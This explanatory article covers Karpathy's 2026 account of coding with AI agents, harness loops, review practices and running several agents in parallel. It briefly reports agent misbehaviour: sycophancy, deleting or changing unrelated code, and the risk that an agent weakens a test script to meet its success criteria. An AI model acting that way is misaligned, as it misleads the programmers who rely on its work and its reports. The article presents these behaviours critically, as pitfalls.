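# How Andrej Karpathy programs with AI agents: the workflow he described on No Priors in March 2026

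## What Karpathy said in March 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla. In December 2025 he began to program mostly by giving written instructions to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and react to the result. He described this way of working to Sarah Guo of the investment firm Conviction in a 66-minute conversation on the firm's technology podcast, No Priors, on 20 March 2026. The interview raised the question of what a skilled programmer still does if a machine types all the code, and how the programmer knows that the code is right.

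The best-known sentence in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026) comes early. "I don't think I've typed like a line of code probably since December," Karpathy told Guo, and he called this an extremely large change. Ma (2026) reported the same words in Fortune a day later, but the headline, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, dropped the hedges "I don't think" and "probably".

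The episode also opens with a clip about having to "express my will to my agents" for sixteen hours a day. The line describes Karpathy, but Guo says it in the full conversation. She was recalling a day when she walked into the office, found him absorbed in something and asked what he was doing. By her account, he answered that he had to code for sixteen hours a day, and that "code" was no longer even the right verb. Karpathy didn't dispute the story, but the figure is a friend's memory of a remark rather than a record of working hours.

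Every quotation from the interview needs some care, because software produced the written versions. The transcript on the Web Directions site has "Cloud Code" for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and "data chat" for nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source project for training a chat model. These errors are easy to spot. The Versolexis transcript of No Priors reads more smoothly, but its errors are harder to notice because they are the names of real things. It has Cursor, a different coding tool, where the other transcript has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it has llm.c, an older Karpathy project, in place of nanochat. Codex is almost certainly right, because the passage contrasts the agent's manner with that of ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, and because Karpathy had singled out Claude and Codex in January as the agents that had improved sharply, according to The Decoder's *Former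 Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The sentence about typing no code is the same in both transcripts, apart from minor punctuation.

### Karpathy's career and his move to Anthropic

Karpathy's website outlines his career. He finished a PhD at Stanford in 2015 on neural networks for images and language, and designed the university's first deep learning course while there. He worked at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017, led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot until 2022, and returned to OpenAI for about a year from 2023. He then founded Eureka Labs, an education company. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), published three days before the interview, described him as an independent researcher.

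Outside the field, Karpathy is probably best known for the phrase "vibe coding". He used it in a February 2025 post to describe a new kind of programming, in which a person describes what they want in plain words and lets the model do the work. Roytburg (2026) points out in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects to Anthropic* that the model he named in that post was Anthropic's.

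On 19 May 2026, two months after the interview, Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the long first stage of training that gives Claude its general knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Because Claude has been his employer's product since that date, his later praise of it deserves less weight and his complaints deserve more.

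Karpathy had himself argued for this discount. In March, Guo asked him why he did not do his research inside one of the big laboratories. He replied that people who work there have a large financial stake in the technology, and that there are things they cannot say and things the organisation would like them to say. He said they feel this pressure even though nobody forces them. He also saw a disadvantage to working outside the laboratories. Because they are opaque, outsiders cannot see what is coming, and their judgment starts to drift. He said that he might want to rejoin one, so his move in May was consistent with what he had said in March.

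Karpathy also preferred Claude in one respect while he was still independent, two months before he took the job. He told Guo that Claude Code felt like a teammate, while Codex was dry and did not seem to care what he was building. (The comparison is pieced together from two transcripts, because one is missing Claude's name and the other has "Cursor" instead of "Codex".)

### How a coding agent handles a small request

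A language model by itself only produces text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the ", which becomes six integers. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so heavy users measure their consumption in tokens.

A model needs a harness to turn its text into actions. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, such as commands for reading a file or running a test, and controls what it may do with them. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, although people commonly use those names for the harness and model together. An agent is a model and harness working together. Willison defines the term in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

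Anthropic's documentation for developers follows one small request through that loop. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, which, judging by its name, probably handles logging in. The tests are short programs that run this code and check its answers. The harness sends the model the request, some general instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a request to run the tests. It cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the command, adds the result, three failures, to the conversation, and sends the longer text back to the model.

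On the next pass, the model's output contains a request for two files, the login code and its tests, and the harness adds their contents. On the pass after that, the output contains a change to auth.ts and another command to run the tests. The harness carries out both, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is only a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Because it contains no tool request, the loop ends, and the harness shows the sentence to the programmer and waits.

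The whole task took four passes and one line of English. A harder request can take dozens of tool calls. The model keeps no memory between passes, so the harness has to resend the conversation each time, including every file and test result collected so far. The context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, limits how long that conversation can get. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account by an OpenAI engineer, notes that the window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls may fill it.

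When the window is nearly full, both Codex and Claude Code replace the conversation so far with a shorter version, which leaves out some details. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that these may include detailed instructions from early in the session. An instruction never to touch the customer database could be lost this way, so programmers put lasting rules in an instruction file, a plain-text file with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Claude Code sends the contents of CLAUDE.md with every request, so the agent still receives those rules after the conversation is shortened. When Karpathy talks about giving an agent better instructions, he often means editing such a file.

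In Claude Code, a programmer can also stop the agent with a key press, or type a correction that the harness passes on as soon as the running commands finish. One setting makes the agent ask before every edit and command, and another limits it to proposing a plan. Developers who build on the same loop can also cap the number of passes or the money spent. With a cap of two passes, the agent in the example would have stopped before it edited anything.

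Anthropic considers an uncapped loop fine for a well-defined task, but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Such a request has no clear stopping point, unlike a request to make failing tests pass. Three passing tests show only that the code gives the answers those tests look for, so somebody still has to judge whether they look for the right ones. For ordinary requests without such a test, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the model stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. A final message that says "fixed" is also model output, so it doesn't verify the fix.

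### What he claimed and what he did not

Press reports of the interview tended to conflate several claims. Noqta's *Karpathy Hasn't Written a Line of Code Since December, Says He's in* (2026) reported that he had not typed a line of code since December, "as AI agents now handle 80% of his work". The 80% was the agents' share of his coding in December, not of all his work, and it was out of date by March.

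Karpathy said, with the hedges already mentioned, that he types no code. He also said that the split between writing code himself and delegating it to agents had flipped from 80/20 to 20/80 in December, and that by March he thought it had gone a lot further. The two claims don't quite fit together. If he still made a fifth of his changes by hand in December, he was typing code then, and there is no reason to think he stopped abruptly at the end of the month. His claim that he types no code is best taken as a rough memory of when he gradually stopped.

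Karpathy still treated reviewing code as part of the job. He told Guo that after handing a feature to each of several agents, one should try to review their work "as best as you can", with an effort that depends on how much one cares about the code. That loose standard leaves room for code that he hardly looks at. His post in January was stricter. He wrote that anyone using agents on code that matters should "watch them like a hawk", because their mistakes had changed from slips of syntax to subtle conceptual errors of the sort a hasty junior developer might make. A person can only catch those errors by understanding what the code is for.

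A February post by Karpathy also supports this. The Decoder quoted his statement that the era of typing code into an editor is over, and gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) gives more of the passage, in which the programmer's new work is to assign tasks in English, then manage and review what the agents do. In the interview, he complained that he sometimes asks for a function and gets back something totally wrong, which he could know only by looking at the result.

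The interview is good evidence of who types the code, but it provides little evidence of how closely Karpathy reads it. "Depending on how much you care" could mean anything from reviewing every line to just checking that the program starts.

### "AI psychosis" and "skill issue"

Karpathy told Guo that he was often in a "state of AI psychosis", meaning that he could not stop thinking about what had become possible. Elsewhere people use the term for delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots, and Ma described Karpathy as "suffering from" a psychosis, which makes it sound like a medical condition. Karpathy said that typing speed no longer limited what one person could build, and he was trying to find the next limit. He also kept seeing other people's ideas on Twitter, most of which sounded good, and felt extremely nervous about not being at the forefront. Axios connected the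 phrase with "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as one can get.

The other phrase, "skill issue", explains why the state does not wear off. It is gamers' slang, used to taunt a player who blames the game after losing, and Karpathy applies it to himself. When an agent fails, he said, it mostly feels as if the agent had the ability and he had not found the way to use it, because his instruction file was not good enough or he had not given the agent a decent tool for remembering things. On this view, every failure is a reason to try again. There is also always another layer to work on, and he called the whole thing "infinite". The work moves from one agent to several, then to their instructions, and then to software that improves the instructions, an idea he connected with AutoResearch, his system for running experiments without a person.

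This makes sense as a working habit, because the user can rewrite the instructions but cannot retrain the model. It is a much weaker explanation of failure, because it fits every failure equally well. Karpathy came close to admitting this later in the conversation, when he said of the more ambitious uses of agents that either "it doesn't fully work or it's a skill issue". He also offered a cause that has nothing to do with the user. Laboratories improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly, so models get better wherever such a check exists. He thought they lag at grasping what he had in mind and at knowing when to ask him a question.

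A programmer who gets a bad result cannot tell from the phrase which of the two has happened, so he has to go back to the job and try clearer instructions. If they fix the result, the fault was probably his, but if the same error persists after several rewrites, the model is more likely at fault.

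## Everyday coding: from writing nanochat by hand to directing agents

In October 2025, two months before agents took over most of his coding, Karpathy released nanochat, a program he had written almost entirely himself. It covers every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT, from turning text into tokens to a web page where people can chat with the finished model. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put it at about 8,000 lines, mostly Python, with a little Rust for handling tokens. Anyone could rent a machine with eight GPUs, the processors that train neural networks, for about $24 an hour and, in four hours, train a model that could just about hold a conversation, at a total cost of roughly $100.

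When asked how much of nanochat's code he had written by hand, Karpathy replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because nanochat was too unlike the code in their training data. On Hacker News, gyomu joked that this explained why the models had never been useful to him either. The joke has a point, because programmers cannot inspect the training data and so can blame it for almost any failure. Karpathy gave a more specific explanation a few days later.

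### Why agents did not help with nanochat

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy's main example concerned the eight GPUs. During training, each GPU works on different text and calculates gradients, numbers that show how to adjust the model to reduce its error. The GPUs then have to combine their gradients to keep their eight copies of the model the same. PyTorch, the library nanochat uses, has a ready-made component for this, Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). Karpathy had left DDP out and written his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the adjustments. The agents kept trying to add it. His code worked but was unconventional, and the agents kept misreading it as ordinary code.

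The agents also added try-catch statements, which let a program handle an error instead of crashing. A company with paying customers usually wants these, but Karpathy had written nanochat for people to read and learn from, and he was happy for it to rely on a few assumptions. Some of the agents' code also called outdated library functions. He could have cleaned all of this up, but then the agents would not have saved him any work.

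Karpathy also complained that describing a change in English took too much typing, a problem that better code would not have fixed. With autocomplete, he went to the line where the code belonged, typed a few letters and accepted the suggestion if it was right. His position in the file already gave the model most of the necessary information.

Gizmodo's report that Karpathy "wrote the whole thing by hand" was slightly too strong. He used autocomplete, in a remark Gizmodo itself quoted, and models wrote some of the code outright. Karpathy told Patel that he had partly vibe-coded the report that nanochat produces, which was routine code where a mistake would do little harm. He also used a model for the Rust code, although he was fairly new to Rust. He already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood, so he did not have to judge the unfamiliar code by reading alone. For harder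 questions he sometimes pasted the whole project into GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, and waited up to 20 minutes for an answer.

When Karpathy said in this interview that "they just don't work", he was explaining why nobody could yet hire an agent in place of an employee, and he had just said that he used Claude and Codex every day. Willison pointed out at the time that Karpathy was using "agent" in this broader sense. The Decoder later summed up the interview as Karpathy "calling AI agents useless", but his experience with nanochat, where he had tried coding agents on real work and gone back to autocomplete, is a better baseline for what happened next.

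### The reversal in December

On 26 January 2026 Karpathy posted a long note on X about the weeks since then. *LLM Coding Notes*, a summary with long quotations, gives more detail on the 80/20 reversal he later described to Guo. In November he did 80% of the work himself, manually with autocomplete, and in December the 20% left to him was "edits+touchups". He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

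Karpathy did not say whether the percentages referred to lines, hours or something else, so they are a rough impression. The November figure also counts autocomplete as manual coding, so a model was already producing some of that code. The bigger change was that in December he mostly described the result in English, instead of choosing where each piece of code went and beginning the line himself, as he had in November.

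Several companies had just released new models. According to Willison's posts, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of that. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) said most practitioners would agree that it was the best model for the next couple of months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, although Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, places it in November.

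Karpathy thought that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. In a February post that Willison quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better quality, tenacity and coherence over long tasks. Coherence means that after dozens of steps an agent still works towards the original goal and hasn't contradicted its earlier decisions. By tenacity he meant that an agent could struggle with a problem for half an hour and then solve it, where a person would have given up for the day. Watching this made him think that stamina had been limiting how much he could do.

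Some outside evidence supports this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task after its context window had filled up and the harness had shortened the conversation, which should help with long jobs. The scores Willison collected also support it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, the new model scored 77.9%, barely above the 77.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September. Its lead was much larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent has to complete whole jobs from the command line. It scored 58.1% on that test, compared with 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

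The date of the change is less certain than the change. Willison and Fowler both point to November, and Fowler adds that the Christmas break gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the new models. Many people may have noticed in December what had been possible since late November. Karpathy's comparison is also loose, because his October complaints concerned one unusual program and his January note doesn't name the projects behind its percentages. But some of his later work was on nanochat itself, and by March he was letting agents run experiments on it overnight without him.

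Karpathy was unsure how to measure the gain in speed. He thought the larger effect was that he did more, according to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a close paraphrase of the note. He now wrote programs that had not been worth the effort before, and he could work on code for which he had previously lacked the knowledge. But a programmer is least able to spot an agent's mistakes in a field he doesn't know.

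### His desk in January and his claim in March

In January Karpathy kept a few Claude Code sessions open on the left of his screen and an IDE, a program for reading and editing code, on the right for "viewing the code + manual edits" (note quoted in a Hacker News thread started by bigwheels, 2026). He wrote in the same passage that the talk of no longer needing an IDE and the excitement about swarms of agents both went too far for now.

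The manual edits are hard to reconcile with what he told Guo in March, because on 26 January he still described them as part of his routine. Either he stopped typing code later than he remembered, or he did not count small corrections, such as changing a number or a name, as typing a line of code. Both statements support the more modest conclusion that by the end of January he rarely wrote new code himself but still read what the agents produced and corrected some of it by hand.

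### The errors he listed and how to catch them

Most of the note's advice about reading code comes from a list of mistakes agents still made. In Karpathy's experience, the most common was making a wrong assumption on the user's behalf and carrying on without checking it.

Suppose a shop in Tokyo asks for a chart of its orders per day without specifying a time zone, and the agent uses UTC, which is nine hours behind Tokyo. An order placed at 8 a.m. on Tuesday then counts towards Monday. The chart looks reasonable, and any tests the agent wrote with the same assumption will pass. To catch the error, the reviewer has to list what the request left open before reading the code, then check how the code handles each point.

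Karpathy also complained that models did not ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. The shop might want the chart to leave out cancelled orders and also to match its accounts, which include them. The chart cannot do both, so a careful colleague would ask which matters more. If the agent just picks one, the code will look consistent, and the reviewer will find the problem only by checking the result against every sentence of the request. Finding the conflict before any code is written takes less work. Karpathy said that things improved in plan mode, where the agent first proposes a plan, but he wanted a lighter version that he could use in the middle of a session.

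A failure to push back is harder to see, because the agent has done what the person asked. If the shop's programmer asks for a page that recalculates ten years of orders at every visit, the agent may well build it. Comparing the code with the request won't reveal the mistake, because it is in the request. The reviewer has to question the design, for instance by asking for alternatives in a new session without revealing which one he prefers. Addy Osmani, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, similarly recommends having the model review its own code with an empty context window, and says that it catches its mistakes that way.

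In January Karpathy still found the models "a little too sycophantic". By March he was happier with Claude, and told No Priors that its praise felt slightly deserved because it reacted less warmly to his half-formed ideas. But he said it answered such ideas with something like "we can implement that". Since this reply raises no objection, a programmer would have to notice the missing enthusiasm to learn anything from it.

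Karpathy also listed bloat. He described agents that produced more than 1,000 lines of inefficient and brittle code. He would ask, "umm couldn't you just do this instead?", and they would agree at once and cut it to 100 lines. Tests don't catch this, because the long version passes them too. The reviewer has to know that a short solution exists, and it helps to guess the size of a change before looking at it. The problem continued after the winter. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying later that the code still sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because of its copied passages and awkward abstractions.

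Finally, agents sometimes changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task. This is the easiest error to catch, because programmers can display a diff, a list of every line that a change added or removed. If the shop asked for a chart and the diff includes refund code, the reviewer should find out why. The reviewer also has to check the deletions, since the finished file doesn't show what was removed.

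Other programmers have turned the list into standing instructions for agents. *Andrej Karpathy Guidelines* (2026), for example, includes the rule "State your assumptions explicitly" and a ban on features that nobody requested. These rules are sensible, but Karpathy reported that the errors continued "despite a few simple attempts" to prevent them through CLAUDE.md. A better file might prevent more of them, but it would be unwise to read the agents' code less carefully because of it.

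For people new to agents, ezyang (2026) suggests turning off automatic acceptance of edits for a while and reading each one as it appears. He thinks modern agents work better with automatic acceptance on, and recommends the exercise only to learn what the models tend to do.

### Success criteria instead of steps

Karpathy's main technique is to build some of this checking into the task. "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go," he wrote in the passage that *LLM Coding Notes* quotes. He had found models exceptionally good at looping until they met a specific goal. A programmer can have the agent write tests first and then make them pass, or connect it to a browser so it can see whether a page works. He also suggested starting with a simple algorithm that is very likely correct, then asking the agent to make it faster without changing its answers.

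A small accounting problem shows how this last method works. A program receives a list of payments in whole euros and has to count the pairs that add up to 100. The simple version compares every payment with every later one and counts the pairs with that sum. It's clearly correct but slow. A list of n payments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 payments require about five billion comparisons.

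The programmer checks this version by hand on a few short lists and then gives the agent its criteria. The new function must return the same count as the old one on 10,000 generated lists, and it must process 100,000 payments in under a second. The agent may not edit the old function or the comparison script, since it could otherwise meet the criteria by weakening the check. Willison has observed that an agent can act on "make it faster" once it has a script that measures speed.

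A good solution goes through the list once and keeps a tally of how often each amount has appeared. When it reaches a payment of 30, it looks up how many 70s came before, adds that number to the count, and then records the 30 in the tally. This takes 100,000 steps instead of five billion.

Suppose the agent makes a plausible mistake and writes a fast function that records only whether an amount has appeared, not how many times. On the list 30, 70, 20, both functions return 1. On the list 50, 50, 50, the slow function returns 3 because every pair of payments counts. The fast one returns 2 because it adds nothing at the first 50 and one at each of the others. The comparison fails, the harness adds the failing list to the conversation, and the agent tries again.

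The comparison finds this mistake only if the generated lists contain repeated amounts. If the script draws a few random payments between one euro and a million, hardly any pair will add up to 100, and both functions will return zero nearly every time. All 10,000 comparisons could then pass even though the fast function is wrong. A better test would include many short lists containing only 40s, 50s and 60s, where repeats and matches are common. The programmer still has to think about how the fast function could go wrong, even though he no longer has to write it.

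He also has to be sure that the slow function computes what the accountant wants. If the accountant wants to use each payment only once, the list 50, 50, 50 contains one usable pair, and both functions are wrong even if they always return the same result. Osmani raises the same objection to Karpathy's technique in general, saying it works only if the success criteria are correct.

Programmers used simple reference versions long before they had agents. softwaredoug (2022) advised always writing the "dumb, slow, but obviously correct version" first and maintaining it over the long term. Karpathy's Python tokenizer served the same purpose while he was writing nanochat's Rust code. Willison quotes a much larger case, in which a developer of the Ladybird web browser used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust. He required the old and new versions to produce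 byte-for-byte identical output. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of several months.

The Ladybird developer still decided what to translate, in which order, and what the Rust should look like. He steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts rather than just stating the goal and watching. Identical output could show that the translation was faithful, but not that anyone would want to maintain the code. Karpathy's 1,000-line constructions might also have met their success criteria.

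Automatic checks can replace much of the code reading if a company spends enough on them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a former employer that did not review code by default and relied on randomly generated tests instead. About 1,000 machines ran the tests around the clock, and the company had as many test engineers as logic designers, roughly 20 of each. For some work, a criterion for success is hard to write. A commenter in the thread that bigwheels started asked how anyone could define success in advance for a video game, where much depends on how it looks and feels to play.

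### Fading skill and code that nobody understands

Within weeks of switching to agents, Karpathy wrote in January that he was "slowly starting to atrophy" his ability to write code manually. He did not think this would stop him from reviewing code, because writing and reading code are different abilities. Writing requires a programmer to recall many small details, mostly syntax, that a reader can see on the screen. This is his impression of himself, and researchers have since run trials on what happens to other programmers' skills.

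Osmani accepts that people can review code they could no longer write, but he thinks this makes it easy to approve code without understanding it. He had done so himself the week before, when Claude built a feature he had been putting off for days. The tests passed, so he skimmed the code and merged it. "Three days later I couldn't explain how it worked," he writes. He uses Jeremy Twei's term "comprehension debt" for the growing amount of code in a project that its programmers do not understand.

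Karpathy was forgetting how to write code, whereas Osmani could presumably still have written the feature but had never studied this version of it. Ten more minutes of reading might have helped Osmani, though practice in writing code would not have helped him much. His story is mainly a warning that an agent can produce code faster than anyone can read it carefully.

Something Karpathy said three months earlier is a better argument against his optimism. Asked how people should learn from nanochat, he told Patel they should rebuild it without copying and pasting. "If I can't build it, I don't understand it," he said, attributing the line to the physicist Richard Feynman. He explained that building something forces people to discover gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. If that is right, a reviewer who has stopped building loses the usual way of finding out what he has misunderstood,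 as well as his grasp of syntax. The errors on Karpathy's January list are mostly conceptual, so he would need that understanding to catch them. ezyang similarly advises people who work out where code should go by typing it to keep typing, at least at first.

Osmani's remedies include writing some features by hand and asking the agent to explain its approach. He also doubts that Karpathy's 80% applies everywhere. He argues that it suits personal projects, prototypes and small teams starting from nothing, where people can throw code away and still keep the whole program in their heads. In an old codebase, many rules exist only in the developers' memories, and an agent cannot follow a rule that nobody has written down. nanochat was a new project with one main author, so Karpathy's experience with it is weak evidence of how agents would work on something like a bank's payment system.

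Osmani is less reliable on how common the new way of working is. He cites a poll of 5,000 developers by the programmer Armin Ronacher, and first reports that 44% of them write less than a tenth of their code by hand. Later he says the same 44% write more than nine tenths of it by hand. At most one of these can be right, so we can't tell from the article how many programmers had made the same switch as Karpathy by January.

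## Running several agents on one codebase

In February 2026 Karpathy asked an agent to build a web dashboard showing an AI analysis of the video from his home cameras. The model, which can process both video and text, would run on his DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer made for AI work. He estimated that the job would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

Karpathy described the job in one long sentence, which gu-log reproduces. He gave the agent the computer's network address, his username and his password, and told it to log in and set up SSH keys, which allow later logins without the password. The agent then had to install vLLM, a program that makes a model available to other software, download the model Qwen3-VL and measure its performance. After that, it had to create a server that accepts videos and a basic web page for it. It also had to "test everything" and register the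 system with systemd, the part of Linux that can start programs automatically. Finally, Karpathy asked it to save notes for itself and write him a report.

The agent ran for about 30 minutes. It hit several problems, looked up solutions online, fixed them and came back with the report, while Karpathy did nothing. He never did the work by hand, so the weekend estimate is a guess and the time saved is uncertain. Neither gu-log nor The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* mentions how well the dashboard analysed the footage or how much of the code Karpathy read afterwards.

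The agent could easily check most of the steps, such as whether a login worked or a server returned an answer. The request also relied on Karpathy's own knowledge, since someone who had never heard of vLLM or systemd could not have asked for them by name. He made a similar point when asked how beginners would fare. "It's not magic, it's delegation," he wrote, adding that people go faster when they understand what the AI is doing for them and which parts are hard.

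### Macro actions and Steinberger's terminals

While one agent works alone for half an hour, the person can start another. On No Priors, Karpathy described programming in "macro actions", units of work much larger than a line or a function. One agent gets a new feature, and a second gets a feature that won't interfere with the first. A third might do research while a fourth plans a later change. Research and planning are the safest work to add, because neither has to change code. The person then reviews the results by Karpathy's loose standard of "as best as you can".

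Karpathy's role model for this was Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created OpenClaw. He recalled a photo of Steinberger in front of a monitor tiled with agents. Each job took about 20 minutes if the prompt was good and the AI model was set to high effort. Steinberger had ten repositories checked out and moved between them, handing out work. A repository contains a project's files and their change history, and checking one out means making a working copy. Karpathy didn't say whether these were ten copies of one project or ten different projects.

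Steinberger's own account, in *Just Talk To It*, is a little different. He described running three to eight Codex agents in a three-by-three grid of terminal windows, most of them working in the same folder. He worked alone on a web app of about 300,000 lines, a browser extension, a mobile app and a few other programs, and agents wrote practically all of the code.

Willison (2025) linked to the post on 14 October 2025, the same month Karpathy found that agents didn't help with nanochat. Steinberger's main app used React, a very popular library for web pages, so the models had presumably trained on a lot of similar code. Their training data contained little like nanochat, so when agents "started working" probably depended partly on what a programmer was building.

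Steinberger also reviews less code than Karpathy advised in January. Second Brain's *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, a summary of a later post, reports that he rarely reads code but watches the agent's output go by and inspects important parts. In an interview that Stellar Moments summarises, he said of changes other people sent in, "I read the prompts more than I read the code." He asked contributors not to send small fixes, because reviewing one took him ten times as long as having Codex make it.

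### Keeping the agents' changes apart

Before starting a job, Steinberger estimates its "blast radius", meaning how long the change will take and how many files it will touch. He can run many small changes at once, or one large change and a few small ones. He found that running several large changes at once makes it impossible to save each agent's work separately and much harder to undo a change that goes wrong.

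When he can't estimate the size of a change, he asks the agent for a few options before it edits anything. If a job runs longer than expected, he interrupts it and asks for its status, then decides whether to redirect it, stop it or let it continue. Pollock's *How to AI Code in parallel* describes another method, which the programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder calls sending out a scout. A programmer gives an agent a difficult task, without intending to keep the code, to see which files it changes and where it gets stuck.

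Programmers usually keep simultaneous changes apart with git, a program that records a project's history. Each saved set of changes is a commit, and a branch is a separate line of commits. Git can create worktrees, which are extra working folders that share one history but can each have a different branch open. An agent in its own worktree cannot overwrite another agent's files. When both agents have finished, git merges their branches by comparing each with the version they started from. It keeps any change that only one agent made, but if both changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict that a person or an agent has to resolve.

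Two agents' changes can conflict even when they edit different lines. Suppose an online shop has a function that returns an order's total in euros, and two agents are working in separate copies of the shop's code. One agent changes the function to return cents and updates every place that uses it. The other adds free delivery for orders over €50 by checking whether the total is greater than 50. Each agent's tests pass in its own copy, and git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict. In the merged program, the function returns 4,500 for a €45 order, so the shop delivers it for free.

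Solmaz, writing about merging two sets of changes, notes that conflicts like this appear only when the type checker or the tests run. A type checker looks for mismatched kinds of data and could easily miss this error, because euros and cents are both numbers. A test that a €45 order pays for delivery would catch it, but only if someone runs the tests again after the merge. Solmaz recommends leaving predictable steps, such as fetching and comparing versions, to ordinary code. A model is useful where the two changes have to be understood together, and in the shop it could work out that the new rule should now compare the total with 5,000.

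Steinberger tried worktrees but went back to the shared folder. He ran his app on one development server and tested several changes at once by clicking through it. A branch for each change would have required several servers, which he expected to be slow and annoying, and Twitter login worked only from web addresses he had registered. He still used a separate folder for experiments. While he was writing his post, one agent was rebuilding an import tool in its own folder because he wasn't sure the approach was right, and the code in the main folder was being tidied.

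His arrangement suits one person testing one website. Render's *Four minutes after midnight Codex said the page was live* reports that building OpenAI's Codex app took up to five, six or seven copies of the app running at once, so that agents could work on several projects. Render sells hosting and has an interest in that conclusion, but the technical reason for separate copies is sound. An agent can't tell whether its own change broke the app if another agent is changing the same running copy.

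In a shared folder, agents need rules about saving their work. Steinberger spent a lot of effort on instructions that make each agent commit exactly the files it edited. But if two agents have edited the same file, committing it saves both agents' changes together. He also uses a saved command to tell the model that several agents are working in the folder. Without it, when an automatic check fails, the model may try to undo changes it didn't make.

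Steinberger kept these git rules in an instruction file of about 800 lines. The file also covered the product, his naming conventions, how to change the database, how to test, and which React patterns he preferred. Codex wrote the file. Whenever something went wrong, Steinberger asked it to add a short note, and he called the result "organizational scar tissue". He could delete notes as the models improved. For example, Sonnet 4.0 had needed guidance on version 4 of Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, but newer models did not.

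### How many agents one person can supervise

Git can keep ten agents' changes apart, but one person still has to request and review them all. A simple calculation shows how quickly that person runs out of time. The 20-minute job comes from Karpathy's description of Steinberger, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each job runs for *a* minutes and takes *h* minutes of the person's time, including writing the request and reviewing the result. Each agent can complete one job every *a* + *h* minutes, so one person can keep at most (*a* + *h*)/*h* agents busy. If *a* is 20 and *h* is 4, the limit is 24/4, or six agents. If careful review raises *h* to 12, the limit falls to 32/12, or fewer than three. With the same 20-minute runs, keeping ten agents busy leaves the person about 2.2 minutes for each job, which might be enough to request a new button and click on it, but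 not to review a large feature properly.

More agents don't help once the person is fully occupied. If each job takes four minutes of the person's time, they can complete at most 15 jobs an hour, and six agents are enough to reach that limit. Faster models don't raise the limit either. If the same jobs took four minutes to run instead of 20, two agents would be enough to reach it. In *Fast Models Need Slow Developers*, Chieng (2026) describes running ten agents at once as a way to cope with slow code generation. With faster models, she recommends smaller changes and more frequent checks.

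Longer jobs raise the limit only if they don't take proportionally longer to review. A job that runs for 40 minutes and needs eight minutes of attention still allows six agents. The dashboard job ran for half an hour but was quick to check, because it ended with a web page that Karpathy could open and try. If he had been building it for a security company, he would have needed much more time to check it. The formula also leaves out the time people need to switch between jobs. If it takes two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, *h* rises from four minutes to six, and the limit falls from six agents to four.

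By the summer, Steinberger himself had given up the grid. He had joined OpenAI, and he spoke at the end of *The Golden Age of AI Engineering*, a presentation by his colleagues Embiricos and Huet (2026) at a San Francisco conference that AI Engineer (2026) held from 28 June to 2 July. He said that juggling ten or more terminals had felt like peak productivity in January but now seemed "a little bit silly". He had thought he was orchestrating the agents, but he said he was really "polling", a computing term for repeatedly checking whether something has finished.

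Steinberger now mostly talks to one long-running agent that manages the others. When someone reports a problem with one of his open-source projects, this manager compares the report with the project's goals and may start a worker agent to investigate, write a change and run the tests. Another agent can review the result. Steinberger then receives the original report and the proposed change, sometimes with a video or a running copy of the program, and decides what to do. He no longer watches the code as the agents write it, as he had to with earlier models.

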